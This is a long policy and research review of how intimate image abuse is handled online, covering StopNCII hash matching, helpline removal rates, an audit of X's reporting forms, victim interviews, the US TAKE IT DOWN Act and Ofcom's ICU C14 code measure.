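Staff at the Revenge Porn Helpline ask websites to remove images on a client's behalf. They reported 20,841 images for people who first contacted them in 2025, and another 4,165 for older cases. According to Mortimer, over 94% had come down by the time of the report. SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2024* gives the helpline's rate for 2024 as 90.9%.

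StopNCII's match rate of 2% is much lower, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The helpline divides removals by images that staff knew were online, whereas the 2% is matches divided by all hashes, including those of pictures that nobody ever tried to post. The helpline's rate would also be much lower if it counted every client who feared a posting.

The helpline's removal rate leaves out copies that staff never found. If a picture is on 20 websites and staff find ten and get them all taken down, they can report a 100% removal rate while half the copies remain. The rate also includes images that came down only after weeks of repeated requests. By then people may have saved and reposted them, which a block at upload would have prevented.

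A fair comparison would use the same denominator for both services, such as all copies of a known set of pictures posted on a given group of sites. Researchers would compare the share of copies removed and how long removal took. They would also have to allow for the types of site, because helpline staff can approach any website, including pornography sites that do not use StopNCII's hashes. The helpline's 94% rate may therefore combine a higher rate on cooperative platforms with a lower one elsewhere.

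NCMEC publishes one of the missing figures, the average time to removal, for its own staff-led work. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, it sent platforms over 172,000 notices about images of children in 2025, and removal took an average of 2.6 days. That average can't include images that were never taken down, such as those a site refuses to remove.

Accounts of the helpline's totals differ. Mortimer writes that staff had reported over 450,000 images since 2015, with more than 90% removed. SWGfL, on a web page about the same report, describes all 450,000 as removed. The difference could be as many as 45,000 images, which may still be online.

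Some people also appear in both services' figures, because helpline staff referred 22.5% of their cases to StopNCII in 2025. A client might ask staff to remove the copies already online and use the hashes to block new ones. If no new copy appears, neither service can tell whether the removals or the hashes prevented it.

### What platforms know and do not publish

Participating platforms could supply much of the missing data. They can record how many matches they get, what share of those moderators reject, and how many accounts try again after a block. They can also measure how long each matching image was visible and how many people viewed it. Reddit said in 2024 that an internal analysis had found that StopNCII matches reduced users' exposure to abusive images, but it gave no figures.

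Missed matches are harder to count because the software does not flag them. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) describes how companies can look for them by checking samples of posts that the software passed and images that users reported. A platform that did this could estimate its miss rate on real uploads instead of test pictures. Under the guidance, companies should document how well their systems perform, but need not publish the results.

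SWGfL also holds some of the data. Platforms can tag a hash as confirmed or as a false positive. Every partner can see the tags, so companies can warn one another about a bad hash, although StopNCII's guidance for victims does not mention this. SWGfL reports no evidence of malicious use and no complaints from partners about false positives. The number of hashes with each tag would be stronger evidence, since a moderator who can quickly dismiss a wrong match has little reason to complain.

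Companies may have reasons to withhold some details, since revealing which edits their software misses would help people evade it. But publishing the yearly number of matches and rejected matches, along with the median time online, would give an abuser nothing useful.

No company's logs can show how many perpetrators gave up. Victims could help, but StopNCII keeps their email addresses for only about three days, so it cannot contact them later. It could instead invite them to report, on the page where they check their cases, whether anyone carried out the threat and where. Respondents would be self-selected, but their answers would begin to distinguish cases where the perpetrator gave up from cases where the system failed.

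### What Ofcom concluded

In May 2026, Ofcom decided that the evidence was good enough to recommend hash matching to certain services. It concluded that the technology is "an effective tool for detecting intimate images" shared without consent. It also predicted that using StopNCII's database, or one at least as good, would "materially reduce the prevalence" of this abuse on those services.

There is solid evidence that hash matching detects copies. In tests, PDQ and PhotoDNA recognised most resized and compressed copies, and platforms have confirmed tens of thousands of real matches. Matching plausibly also makes the abuse less prevalent, because each confirmed match is an upload that would otherwise have gone live or stayed up for longer. But there are no public figures for how prevalent the abuse was on any platform before and after it adopted the hashes, so the size of any reduction is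 unknown.

Ofcom estimated that maintaining a matching system would cost £5,000 to £88,000 a year. The chief executive of OnlyFans told a parliamentary committee that the first phase of its integration took about 80 hours of engineering time, with four or five hours a month afterwards. At that cost, a regulator can recommend matching without knowing the exact size of the benefit. Blocking even a modest number of images could justify the expense, especially given how severe the harm to each victim can be.

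That reasoning supports requiring platforms to use hash matching, but not telling victims that the problem is solved. An Ofcom official told ITV News that under the recommendation "you need to report it once", according to STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. One report is enough only for copies that the software recognises on platforms that use the hash. The same article describes images of this kind that anyone could find online within seconds.

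Ofcom may provide better evidence. It has asked researchers and victims' groups how effectively companies are tackling intimate image abuse and other harms to women and girls, and plans to publish a report in summer 2027. Platforms' figures on how many images they matched, how many they missed and how long images stayed online would be far more useful to it than another total of hashes.

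## What audits and interviews found

Researchers can test a platform without its cooperation by posting an image, reporting it and timing the response. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this on X, formerly Twitter. The study tested how X handles victims' reports, not how it uses hashes, but the results are also relevant to hash matching because a StopNCII match has no effect until the platform acts on it.

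### Fifty fake nudes on X

The researchers used an image generator to make nude pictures of five women who do not exist. They posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, for a total of 50 posts. Posing as the women, they reported each post separately. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity, writing that the photo showed them and that they had not agreed to its posting. They reported the other 25, which contained the same five pictures, through X's copyright form, writing that they owned the photo. That form is for notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires platforms to remove infringing copies promptly. The researchers watched the posts for three weeks.

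| | Copyright form | Non-consensual nudity form |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reported | 25 | 25 |
| Time online before the report | 17–19 days | 10–12 days |
| Removed within three weeks | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | – |
| Posting accounts suspended | 5 of 5, temporarily | 0 of 5 |
| Form asks for official ID | No | Yes |
| Form asks for street address | Yes | No |

X seems to have handled the copyright reports in batches, since all the copies of one woman's picture came down within minutes. The 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. If X had acted on five of ten batches regardless of the form used, the probability that all five would be copyright batches is 1 in 252.

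Legal incentives are the most plausible explanation. A platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks a lawsuit. In 2024, no federal law required X to remove an intimate image of an adult, and a law called Section 230 protected X from most claims over what its users posted. "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't," Li said in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026), an article from the University of Michigan.

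The two forms also differed in ways unrelated to the law. The nudity form asked for official identification, which a fictional woman does not have, so X may have set some reports aside as incomplete. However, when the researchers sent a copyright notice that was too short during a trial run, X asked for more information. It did not respond to the nudity reports at all, though it could have asked for the missing identification.

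In another trial run, the researchers posted the same picture twice on X and reported one copy for copyright infringement. The other copy stayed up, even when the same account had posted both. Finding identical copies is the easiest task for any hash, so X either did not compare reported pictures with its other posts or did not act on the results.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Law of One's Own* that copyright is a poor substitute for a working form to report nude images. The copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, so a woman whose partner photographed her is unlikely to have a claim. X also forwards the copyright notice, including the complainant's name and street address, to the person who posted the picture, who could be the man the victim is trying to get away from.

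### Safeguards and limits

The researchers used pictures of invented women to avoid circulating pictures of real victims. Image generators sometimes reproduce faces from their training data, so the team ran each face through facial recognition and reverse image searches and kept only those that matched nobody. They did not promote the posts, which averaged eight views each. They chose X over Reddit partly because volunteers moderate much of Reddit and would have had to look at the pictures. Their university's review board decided the project was outside its remit because it involved no human subjects. The researchers took this as a sign that such boards offer limited ethical guidance.

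These precautions made the test less realistic. The posts came from new accounts with few followers, and hardly anyone saw them. X might respond faster to a picture that thousands of people are sharing, or to a victim whose lawyer writes to the company. All five invented women were young and white, so the audit cannot show whether X treats other victims differently. The audit covered only X in 2024, so its 0% removal rate may not hold for Instagram or for X today.

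### What changed in May 2026

The 48-hour removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act took effect on 19 May 2026. In the week before, Indicator checked 16 platforms three times for a way to report AI-made intimate images (*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*). By the deadline, it had found a reporting option on every platform except Apple's App Store. X had added one that names the Act.

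Some of these forms were hard to find. Bluesky required an account, and none of the options in Snap's app mentioned deepfakes. Indicator also cites a review by Rachel Keels, a student at Cornell Tech, who found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the platforms' free forms down the search results.

Victims therefore have more places to report than they did in 2024, but Indicator did not test whether platforms removed anything. The X audit's conference publication is dated October 2026, but its evidence comes from a 2024 test. If researchers repeated the same test and X now removed most pictures reported through its nudity form, that would support Li's view that the company responds to legal pressure.

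Some sites may not respond to any law. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes one that appears to ignore both copyright notices and TAKE IT DOWN requests and offers no formal way to request removal. 4chan seems to accept requests, but its posts disappear within days, so a request will probably arrive too late to make much difference.

### What people who share intimate images fear

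Interviews can show why people use or avoid a protective tool, which an audit cannot. For *Did They F***ing Consent to That?*, Qin, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 adults in 14 European countries who had shared intimate pictures of themselves in the past year. Of the participants, 24 were sex workers and 28 shared pictures only in their private lives. The interviews took place between August and November 2022, less than a year after StopNCII opened. By then, 42% of the participants had experienced image-based abuse.

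Their main fear was that someone they had sent a picture to would pass it on. One participant said that people trade such pictures in private Telegram and WhatsApp groups, where the person pictured would never see them. More than a third also worried about hacking and data breaches, and almost a third about someone finding the pictures on a shared device or account. One said that cousins, a mother or a grandmother might pick up the phone at any time and look through the photo gallery.

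These fears complicate the advice to keep a copy for hashing. Deleting a picture protects against a curious relative or a stolen phone, but StopNCII needs the file to create a hash. A woman can hash her pictures and then delete them, but only if she already knows about the service. If she clears her phone after a breakup and hears about StopNCII a month later, she has no file left to hash.

Hawkes and colleagues report that Qin's team also found participants worried that someone could link the hashes of their images back to them. That risk comes mainly from someone who has both the picture and the hash list. People with more to lose from exposure may weigh even a small risk heavily. Some of the sex workers had hidden their work from their families, and one participant had taken extra care because an ex-partner was closeted and came from a religious family.

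StopNCII offers little to many sex workers because it excludes commercial pictures. One participant's colleagues had warned that every performer's photos eventually turn up on free sites. Other participants relied on their own precautions, such as never showing their faces.

For convenience, about half of the participants sent pictures through whatever messaging app they were already using, often in the middle of a conversation. People who won't switch apps to be safer probably won't stop to hash each picture before sending it. Most hashing is therefore likely to happen after a threat or a breakup, when the perpetrator may already have posted the picture.

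The researchers recruited through social media, community organisations and personal contacts, and held the interviews in English. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had a degree. Interviews like these can uncover fears that survey designers would not think to ask about, but they can't show how common those fears are in the wider population.

### What victims went through

Li, who led the X audit, also led a study of victims, *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025). The team interviewed 13 adults in the United States between April and August 2025, usually for well over an hour. All had at least started to report images to a platform, so the study leaves out people who never started a report, including any who could not find the form.

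**Awareness.** Only one of the 13 listed StopNCII among the services they had dealt with, and nobody listed Take It Down. Seven of the main incidents happened before StopNCII existed, so this is weak evidence about how well known it is. The man who listed it had learned in 2022 that members of a Discord group were sharing his pictures, and one member then sent him a picture on Instagram as a threat. He had to keep reporting for two to three years. Discord is not on StopNCII's list of partners, so his hashes could not have stopped the sharing there.

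Many victims of image-based sexual abuse never contact a specialist service. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) notes that some tell only friends or post anonymously on social media. *Understanding Help-Seeking and Help-Giving on Social Media for Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Matthews, Wei and Meiklejohn, 2024) found over 100,000 Reddit posts about help for this abuse in relationship and advice communities. Moderators of those communities could reach many victims by pinning a link to StopNCII.

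Hackers stole one participant's nude photos in a Snapchat breach and posted them with identifying details. The participant no longer had the photos, so had to find them on the abusive sites and send Google screenshots. Google removed the links, but the sites uploaded the photos again, and the participant filled in Google's form four to six times, roughly every two or three days. The participant could have made hashes from the screenshots, and a search engine that checked images against them could have caught many of the new copies. But this happened in 2024, before Google had agreed to use StopNCII's hashes.

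Searching can also be dangerous. Harlan and colleagues warn that a victim's own searches may count as interest in the picture and raise its position in search results and recommendations. If her partner has put spyware on her phone, he may see that she is searching for it.

**Repetition and delay.** Li and colleagues spoke to a woman whose pictures stayed on Tumblr for two weeks. By then, people had downloaded them and posted them on other sites, each with a different procedure for her to learn. Another participant reported an impersonation account every day until it came down, and asked friends to report it too. Few victims can ask friends to report a nude picture, because they would have to tell them about it.

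**Trust.** Participants described automated replies and long silences. They objected strongly to platforms leaving pictures up during a review. One girl reported a man on Discord for soliciting sexual images from her, and the server's moderators banned her for "teen self-endangerment". She later told Reddit only part of what had happened, because she feared another ban.

A service that asks for intimate pictures, even just to hash them, faces the same distrust, which careless descriptions make worse. Harlan and colleagues write that StopNCII lets survivors "securely upload their intimate images", but its designers set out to avoid such uploads. If specialists make this mistake, a frightened teenager may well assume that a stranger will see her picture.

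Victims first have to work out which of the platform's terms describes their situation. Harlan and colleagues report that the Center for Democracy & Technology counted 31 terms for this material across eight platforms. People with limited English probably find the forms even harder to use, but Li's and Qin's teams both interviewed only in English.

Younger participants had a further difficulty, because asking an adult for help could mean telling their parents. The girl banned from Discord wanted to talk to an anonymous adult who had no connection with her family. Take It Down offers anonymity but not someone to talk to. Britain's Report Remove offers support from Childline's counsellors, so it may suit some children better, even though an analyst sees the picture.

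### Who should do the work

Victim-initiated hashing lets the person in the picture decide whether to act, which a blanket ban does not. The woman whose pictures spread from Tumblr had tried for years to get them removed there. They disappeared only when Tumblr banned all nudity in response to US laws against sex trafficking, which also removed pictures that people had chosen to share. She still valued the freedom to share such pictures, and described sexting a partner again as a sign that she had healed.

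Some of Li's participants chose to report to platforms because they could do it alone, without strict religious parents finding out. Another had used copyright notices and wanted a similar process, in which the victim signs a statement that she is in the picture and does not consent, and the other side can reply. StopNCII comes close to this because it takes the victim's word.

But giving a victim control also makes her protection depend on what she knows and how much effort she can manage. Li told Hindi that the TAKE IT DOWN Act "still leaves survivors doing the work" of searching, documenting and repeatedly reporting. Li and colleagues want a central removal system, backed by an independent body that can investigate and order takedowns. In Ms. Magazine's *Raped, Recorded, Shared—Then Abandoned by the System* (2026), Katie Knick of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association calls for free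 legal representation and clear routes to removal.

The British domestic abuse charity Refuge welcomed Ofcom's recommendation on hash matching because blocking an upload prevents harm that removal can't undo, and said it would be critical to monitor how companies carry it out. In *Ofcom Consultation* (2025), Nicole Jacobs, the Domestic Abuse Commissioner for England and Wales, had asked for mandatory matching of adults' images, shared hash databases and regular reviews of how many copies the software finds and how often it is wrong. She argued that girls in their late teens get fewer safeguards than slightly younger girls who face similar risks. She also asked for steady funding for specialist services, because more reporting will mean more people who need help.

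These two positions are compatible. The person in the picture usually has to make the decision about consent, but does not have to be the one who finds copies and fills in forms. Hash matching already does some of that work on participating platforms. Meta's plan to share hashes of images it has removed could reduce the work further, even for people who do not know that a picture of them exists.

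Victims could get help with parts of the reporting process. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes an earlier chatbot that gives survivors emotional support and writes a removal letter in the required form. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets an authorised agent report for a victim, but StopNCII does not let anyone submit a picture on another person's behalf. This rule makes it harder for a controlling partner to misuse the service, but it also means that a victim who cannot bear to look at the picture again has to select the file herself, even if a helpline worker is ready to do it.

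## What happened when removal and matching became legal duties

In 2026 the United States and Britain each gave platforms a legal reason to act on intimate image abuse. Under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a request from the person shown in it, so the victim has to find the image online first. In Britain, Ofcom recommends that certain services check what users post against a hash bank, a measure known as ICU C14. This check can block an image the victim doesn't know about, but only if its hash is in the bank.

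| | TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | Ofcom's ICU C14 |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 19 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| What starts the process | A valid request from the person shown, or her agent | A match between a post and a hash |
| Copies covered | "Known identical copies" on that platform | Copies similar enough for a perceptual match |
| Later uploads | No duty to block them | Checked before, or soon after, users can see them |
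| Legal status | Binding | Recommended, but other effective means will do |
| Highest penalty | $53,088 per violation | 10% of global annual revenue, for breaching the underlying legal duty |

### What a valid request contains

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) requires a written request to include a signature, which can be electronic; enough information for the platform to find the image; a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it was published without consent, with any relevant details; and the person's contact information. A woman could meet these conditions without an identity document by sending a link, her typed name, an email address and two sentences explaining that she sent the picture to a former partner and never agreed to its publication.

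Unlike StopNCII, this procedure doesn't require the victim to have a copy of the image. Someone whose partner secretly filmed her can use it as soon as she finds the video. But she does not stay anonymous, at least to the platform.

The duty applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host what users post, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It doesn't cover email, broadband providers or most sites whose operators choose the content themselves. Search engines don't clearly fit the definition.

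The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Its guide for businesses advises platforms to make it easy for people without an account to request removal, give each request a tracking number, and tell the person whether the image was removed and, if not, why. This advice partly addresses the lack of response that victims described to Li and colleagues.

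The guide also treats AI-made images as covered, but the Act's wording leaves some doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, notes that the criminal part of the Act has separate offences for "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". A platform could argue that Congress left fakes out of the removal duty. The stronger argument seems to be that the duty includes them, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

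### What "identical" leaves out

The Act requires platforms to make "reasonable efforts" to remove "known identical copies" but defines none of these words. A strict reading of "identical" covers only files with the same cryptographic hash, which leaves out even a copy the platform itself has compressed. A broader reading covers any copy that looks the same, and platforms need perceptual hashes to find those.

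Lawyers who advise platforms have noticed the gap. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) says the meaning of "reasonable efforts" is unclear and suggests that companies consider perceptual hashing because it can detect altered copies. ZwillGen's *Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery on Your Platform* (2025) predicts that early FTC cases will provide more guidance and says the agency might look at whether a platform uses standard tools such as PhotoDNA.

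"Known" could mean copies the platform has already noticed, or all the copies it would find if it looked. The FTC guide supports the second meaning, because it says that platforms must find duplicates and that victims need not report each one. On that reading, X would now have to look for second copies like the one it left up in the 2024 audit.

Even on the broadest reading, the duty covers only copies on one platform. The Act doesn't require the platform to stop the former partner from uploading the picture again later, or to warn other companies. The duty also doesn't cover another photograph from the same evening or a second fake made from the same holiday picture, because neither is a copy.

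To fill part of this gap, the FTC's guide suggests that platforms consider hashing the images they remove, so that they can block re-uploads, and sharing the hashes with Take It Down or StopNCII. A single request could then protect a victim on every participating platform, even if she never had a copy to hash herself. But this part of the guide is advice, so a platform that ignores it does not break the Act.

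### Letters, arrests and seizures

The FTC's enforcement of the removal duty has so far consisted mainly of letters. In the week before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Meta, X and Alphabet. On 19 May the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. The site has the same name as NCMEC's hash service, Take It Down, so a teenager looking for the hash service could easily end up on the FTC's site instead.

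The next day the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, because they appeared to have no process for removal requests. In its template letter, the FTC (2026) writes that it has "reason to believe" that the recipient is a covered platform. Orrick notes that the letters are not a formal finding. Companies like these are relatively easy to target, because anyone can see that a website has no request form. To show that a platform missed the 48-hour deadline, the FTC would need the request, the time it arrived and proof that the picture stayed up.

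No FTC lawsuit or penalty under the removal duty was publicly known by early December 2026. The agency was still explaining the law to the public that month, with an event for librarians announced in the FTC's *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

The threat of a penalty may still change what companies do. CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* reports that fines could add up quickly if a platform leaves several copies of an image online. If each copy counted as a violation, ignoring a request that covered 20 copies could cost just over $1 million. That is more than a small forum could afford, though a company like Meta could pay it easily.

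If the FTC took a platform to court, the platform would have some untested defences. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not explain how the removal duty fits with platforms' existing protection under Section 230. A platform could argue that this protection still applies, and the FTC could reply that the newer law overrides it.

Prosecutors have moved faster under the criminal part of the Act, which punishes publishing the images with up to two years in prison if they show an adult and three if they show a minor. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, reported one conviction and two arrests soon after the removal duty began. TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reports that the Justice Department took over several web domains in June. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers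 Momentum* (2026), by NCOSE, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, calls these the first domain seizures under it. A seizure cuts off every picture at that address, including those nobody has reported, but an operator who still has the files can reopen at another address.

### Which services and posts Ofcom's measure covers

Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) sets out measure ICU C14, which applies to image-sharing services at high risk of intimate image abuse if they are mainly pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, or store and share files. The measure also applies to large services at medium risk. Ofcom has since issued the amended codes, according to Global Dating Insights' *Ofcom Strengthens Rules on Non-Consensual Intimate Images*.

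A parallel measure in Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026) covers large general search engines, whatever their risk. Google, which was still not on StopNCII's last published list of partners, now has to match its image results against a suitable hash bank or show that it protects people equally well in another way.

Services should use perceptual matching, which the search code defines to exclude tools that compare pictures by machine learning. PDQ and PhotoDNA therefore fit the definition, but a learned hash such as NeuralHash probably does not. For video, a service may use cryptographic hashes if its hash bank offers nothing better. A service that relies on StopNCII's MD5 hashes can therefore follow the code and still miss a trimmed video.

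The code also asks services to check the pictures they already hold "within a reasonable time", and to check new ones before users can see them or "as soon as practicable" afterwards. The victim's family may therefore still see a new picture before the service checks it.

ICU C14 covers only content that users communicate publicly. It does not cover a picture of a woman that her former partner sends to her brother in a private message, or pictures that members of a private group trade with one another. Trading in private groups was one of the fears that people described to Qin and colleagues.

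### Reviewing the first match

The code has stricter rules for unverified hashes, such as those that victims submit to StopNCII, than for verified ones.

Suppose a woman submits a hash of an intimate picture to StopNCII, and her former partner posts the picture on a forum that follows the code. Because this is the first match with an unverified hash, the forum should review the picture before treating it as illegal. If he posts it again a week later, the forum may remove it automatically if it is confident enough in its matching. If the forum changes its matching settings, it should start again with a review, because a looser threshold can match pictures that the old one excluded. If the hash is verified, the forum can remove even the first match automatically.

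This rule lets services use StopNCII's bank without treating every anonymous submission as proof of abuse. But it can be weakened if the first match is false. For example, the first match might be a stranger's beach photograph that happens to have a similar hash. The moderator clears the photograph but learns nothing about the picture behind the hash. The rule does not by itself require a review of the next match, so the forum would have to decide how much to trust the result.

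The first review doesn't have to involve a person either. According to Ofcom's guidance on human review, a service can use software to decide whether a picture is intimate. The software could reject pictures that aren't intimate, but it could not judge consent.

Ofcom says human moderators should still check an appropriate share of all matches. That share should be larger if the service uses unverified hashes or has set its threshold to catch as many copies as possible. Services are also asked to consider how a mistake would harm the person who posted the picture, including through lost subscription income, and how quickly they could reverse it. A service with good evidence that its matches are accurate can review fewer of them if waiting for a moderator would leave abusive images online.

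### Setting the threshold and correcting the bank

Ofcom lets each service choose its own match threshold, but asks it to balance precision (few false matches) against recall (few missed copies). The table gives an invented example of a site where users post 100 copies of hashed images in a month.

| Setting | Real copies found | False matches | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |
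| Loose | 95 | 285 | 25% | 95% |

The loose setting finds 15 more copies and produces 265 more false matches. An adult site with trained moderators and a serious abuse problem might reasonably choose it, but a site that deletes every match automatically should not. Under the code, services should consider how common the abuse is on their site, how many matches are false and how well they catch the errors. They should review the balance at least every six months and record their reasons in writing.

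If a moderator finds an abusive image whose hash is missing from the bank, the service should also take reasonable steps to add it. Someone who reports a picture to one platform could then be protected on others without having heard of StopNCII. The FTC only suggests this kind of sharing.

The code also asks services to try to get wrong hashes removed. This is simple for a cryptographic match because the upload and the hashed file are the same, so if the upload shows a sofa, the hash is wrong. In a perceptual match, the upload may only resemble the hashed file, and deleting the hash could leave a real victim unprotected. The code therefore lets a service reject a hash based on a perceptual match only if it reasonably believes that the upload's hash and the original hash are exactly the same.

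### The first months of Ofcom's programme

A service can ignore ICU C14 without automatically breaking the law. Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026) explains that the binding duties come from the Online Safety Act, which requires proportionate steps against illegal content. A service that follows the code counts as complying, while one that chooses another method must record it and explain how it meets the duties. Ofcom has said that services without hash matching must prove that their methods are equally effective.

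Ofcom began checking before the measure took effect. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) records that the programme opened on 9 September and focuses on adult sites and instant messaging. The measure covers only public content, so on messaging apps it presumably affects only public channels and groups.

By late October, Ofcom had approached 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were adopting StopNCII's hashes and several had blocked visitors from the UK, though Ofcom gives no exact number for either group. Ofcom also opened investigations that month into the providers of two adult services, which it did not name "due to the nature of these sites". It plans to contact smaller high-risk services next and offer them help with hash matching.

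Several sites that had not used the hashes before will now check uploads against them, which is quick progress for a measure less than a month old. This does not yet show that fewer people suffer the abuse. A site that blocks British visitors keeps its pictures, and people in other countries can still see them. A woman in Leeds might be glad that her colleagues can no longer open the page easily, but the block also makes it harder for her to find and report her own picture.

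Britain is also introducing a removal deadline like the American one. In May, Ofcom's *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) referred to new legislation requiring platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours. In September, Ofcom promised to consult by the end of the year on changing its codes to reflect that law, so detailed guidance is still to come. The two British measures should work well together, because a report would get the first copy removed and that copy's hash could then block later ones.

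### False requests and lawful pictures

Many critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act accept that the abuse is serious but fear that the law will lead platforms to remove too much. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls it "a weapon of mass censorship". For example, a politician might falsely report an embarrassing picture, or a group of harassers might report a performer's lawful posts.

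Platforms have a financial incentive to remove posts. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CyberScoop that no lawyer would think a doubtful post worth a $53,000 risk. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 5% chance of being valid, and that it would certainly pay the full penalty for refusing a valid one. Keeping the post up would have an expected cost of about $2,650, far more than a single post is likely to earn. The Act also protects platforms from claims over good-faith removals, even if the picture turns out to be lawful.

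The criminal part of the Act has an exception for images of adults that are a matter of public concern, but the removal part does not. A journalist who posted a photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners could rely on that exception in a criminal trial, but a platform could not use it to refuse a removal request from one of the prisoners. The Act also gives the person who posted a picture no way to contest its removal.

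It does contain some limits. A request needs a signature and contact details, which may deter some false claims. Platforms are protected only if the facts make unlawful publication "apparent", so a company that deletes everything without looking may not be protected. The FTC can punish only a failure to "reasonably comply", and its guide accepts that platforms will sometimes refuse a request. Orrick advises companies to tell both the requester and the poster what they decided. These limits allow a careful platform to reject a false request, but give it little reason to take the risk.

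Leaving other exceptions out of the removal part has an advantage for sex workers. The crime of publishing an adult's image does not cover anything that the person voluntarily exposed in a commercial setting. The removal duty depends only on whether the person consented to this particular publication. On that wording, a performer whose paid pictures turn up on a free site could demand their removal, although StopNCII would not accept them.

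A mistaken removal can spread if platforms share hashes. If a platform deletes a lawful picture to meet the deadline and then follows the FTC's suggestion to send its hash to StopNCII, other platforms could block the picture too. Under Ofcom's definition, the hash would be verified only if the first platform had determined that the image was abusive. StopNCII would therefore need to record which platform removed an image and why.

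Some of the roughly 50 organisations and people who commented on Ofcom's proposal raised similar worries about unverified hashes. Ofcom's main safeguards are the first-match review, the correction of wrong hashes and users' right to complain. They protect someone who posts a lawful picture better than the American procedure does, because a service should look into a doubtful match and has no fixed 48-hour deadline for doing so. Britain's new removal law could create some of the same pressure as the American one, depending on how Ofcom writes the codes.

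### Small sites, encryption and politics

ZwillGen points out that the American removal duty has no exemption for small businesses or non-profits. A volunteer-run forum has the same 48 hours as Instagram, including at weekends, and its only relief is that the Act requires only "reasonable" compliance. Ofcom's measure exempts most small services, but not those at high risk that are either pornographic or used for storing and sharing files. The British government decided against exempting the very smallest firms because of the harm they can cause. Collectors may trade pictures on a tiny file-sharing site, so size alone would be a poor reason to exempt it.

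The American Act has no exemption for encrypted messaging, according to ZwillGen, but a company cannot search messages it cannot read. Someone who received the picture could report the message, and the company might then be able to delete it, but finding other copies could be impossible without weakening the encryption. The Act's words "known" and "reasonable efforts" may protect a company that cannot search. It is also unclear whether sending a picture to one person counts as publishing it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ordinary meaning of the word suggests not, though one federal court read it more broadly in another case. In Britain, Ofcom avoided the conflict with encryption by limiting ICU C14 to public content, so the measure does not cover private sharing.

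Governments could also misuse these powers. The FTC might pursue a platform that the administration dislikes and overlook the same failures elsewhere. Branum told CyberScoop that she was "very concerned" about the agency's ability to enforce the law fairly, and that it was new to regulating content moderation. A platform could challenge a case in court, probably with free speech as a central issue. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent. Those rulings are only a partial guide, because the laws punish the person who publishes an image and do not require platforms to remove it on request.

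In Britain, a minister can order Ofcom to change a draft code for certain reasons of public policy. The minister chose not to do so for ICU C14. Either House of Parliament could also have rejected the draft during a 40-day period. These checks apply to the wording of the code and give Parliament no say in which platforms Ofcom investigates afterwards.

### What would show that the duties work

The British government acknowledges in its memorandum "a lack of robust quantitative evidence" on the measure's impact. Ofcom plans to use its own surveys and data from the police, charities, companies and researchers. Independent evidence would be especially useful because Ofcom has partnered with SWGfL, whose hash bank it recommends.

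In the United States, researchers could repeat the 2024 audit of X on several platforms. They could post an original, a resized and a cropped version of the same invented nude, report only the original, and see which versions come down within 48 hours. This would show what each platform treats as identical. They could also send requests about pictures that are plainly not intimate. If platforms removed those too, the critics' fear of over-removal would be much better supported. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so tests like these may be the only way for outsiders to learn how platforms handle requests.

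The number of complaints to the FTC would be a poor substitute, because it could rise if platforms were ignoring more requests or if more victims had heard of the website.

In Britain, high-risk services that are neither pornographic nor used for file sharing fall under ICU C14 only if they have more than 700,000 monthly users. Services just above and just below that threshold should otherwise be much alike, so if hashed images began to disappear faster from the larger ones than from the smaller ones after September 2026, the measure would be the likely cause. There may be too few such services for a firm result. Companies also assess their own risk, so some could have avoided the measure by understating it.

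The best evidence for either country would still be platforms' unpublished figures on views and repeat uploads. Researchers would also need to count copies that British users cannot see, because otherwise a site that blocked those users would look like a complete success even if it kept every picture.

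## What hash matching reaches and misses when images are generated

The American removal duty and Ofcom's matching measure both act on pictures that already exist. A former partner has a fixed number of real photographs to post, but someone with an image generator can keep making new pictures. The effect of hash matching therefore depends on how many different fakes people make and how often they repost each one.

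### Models that depict particular people

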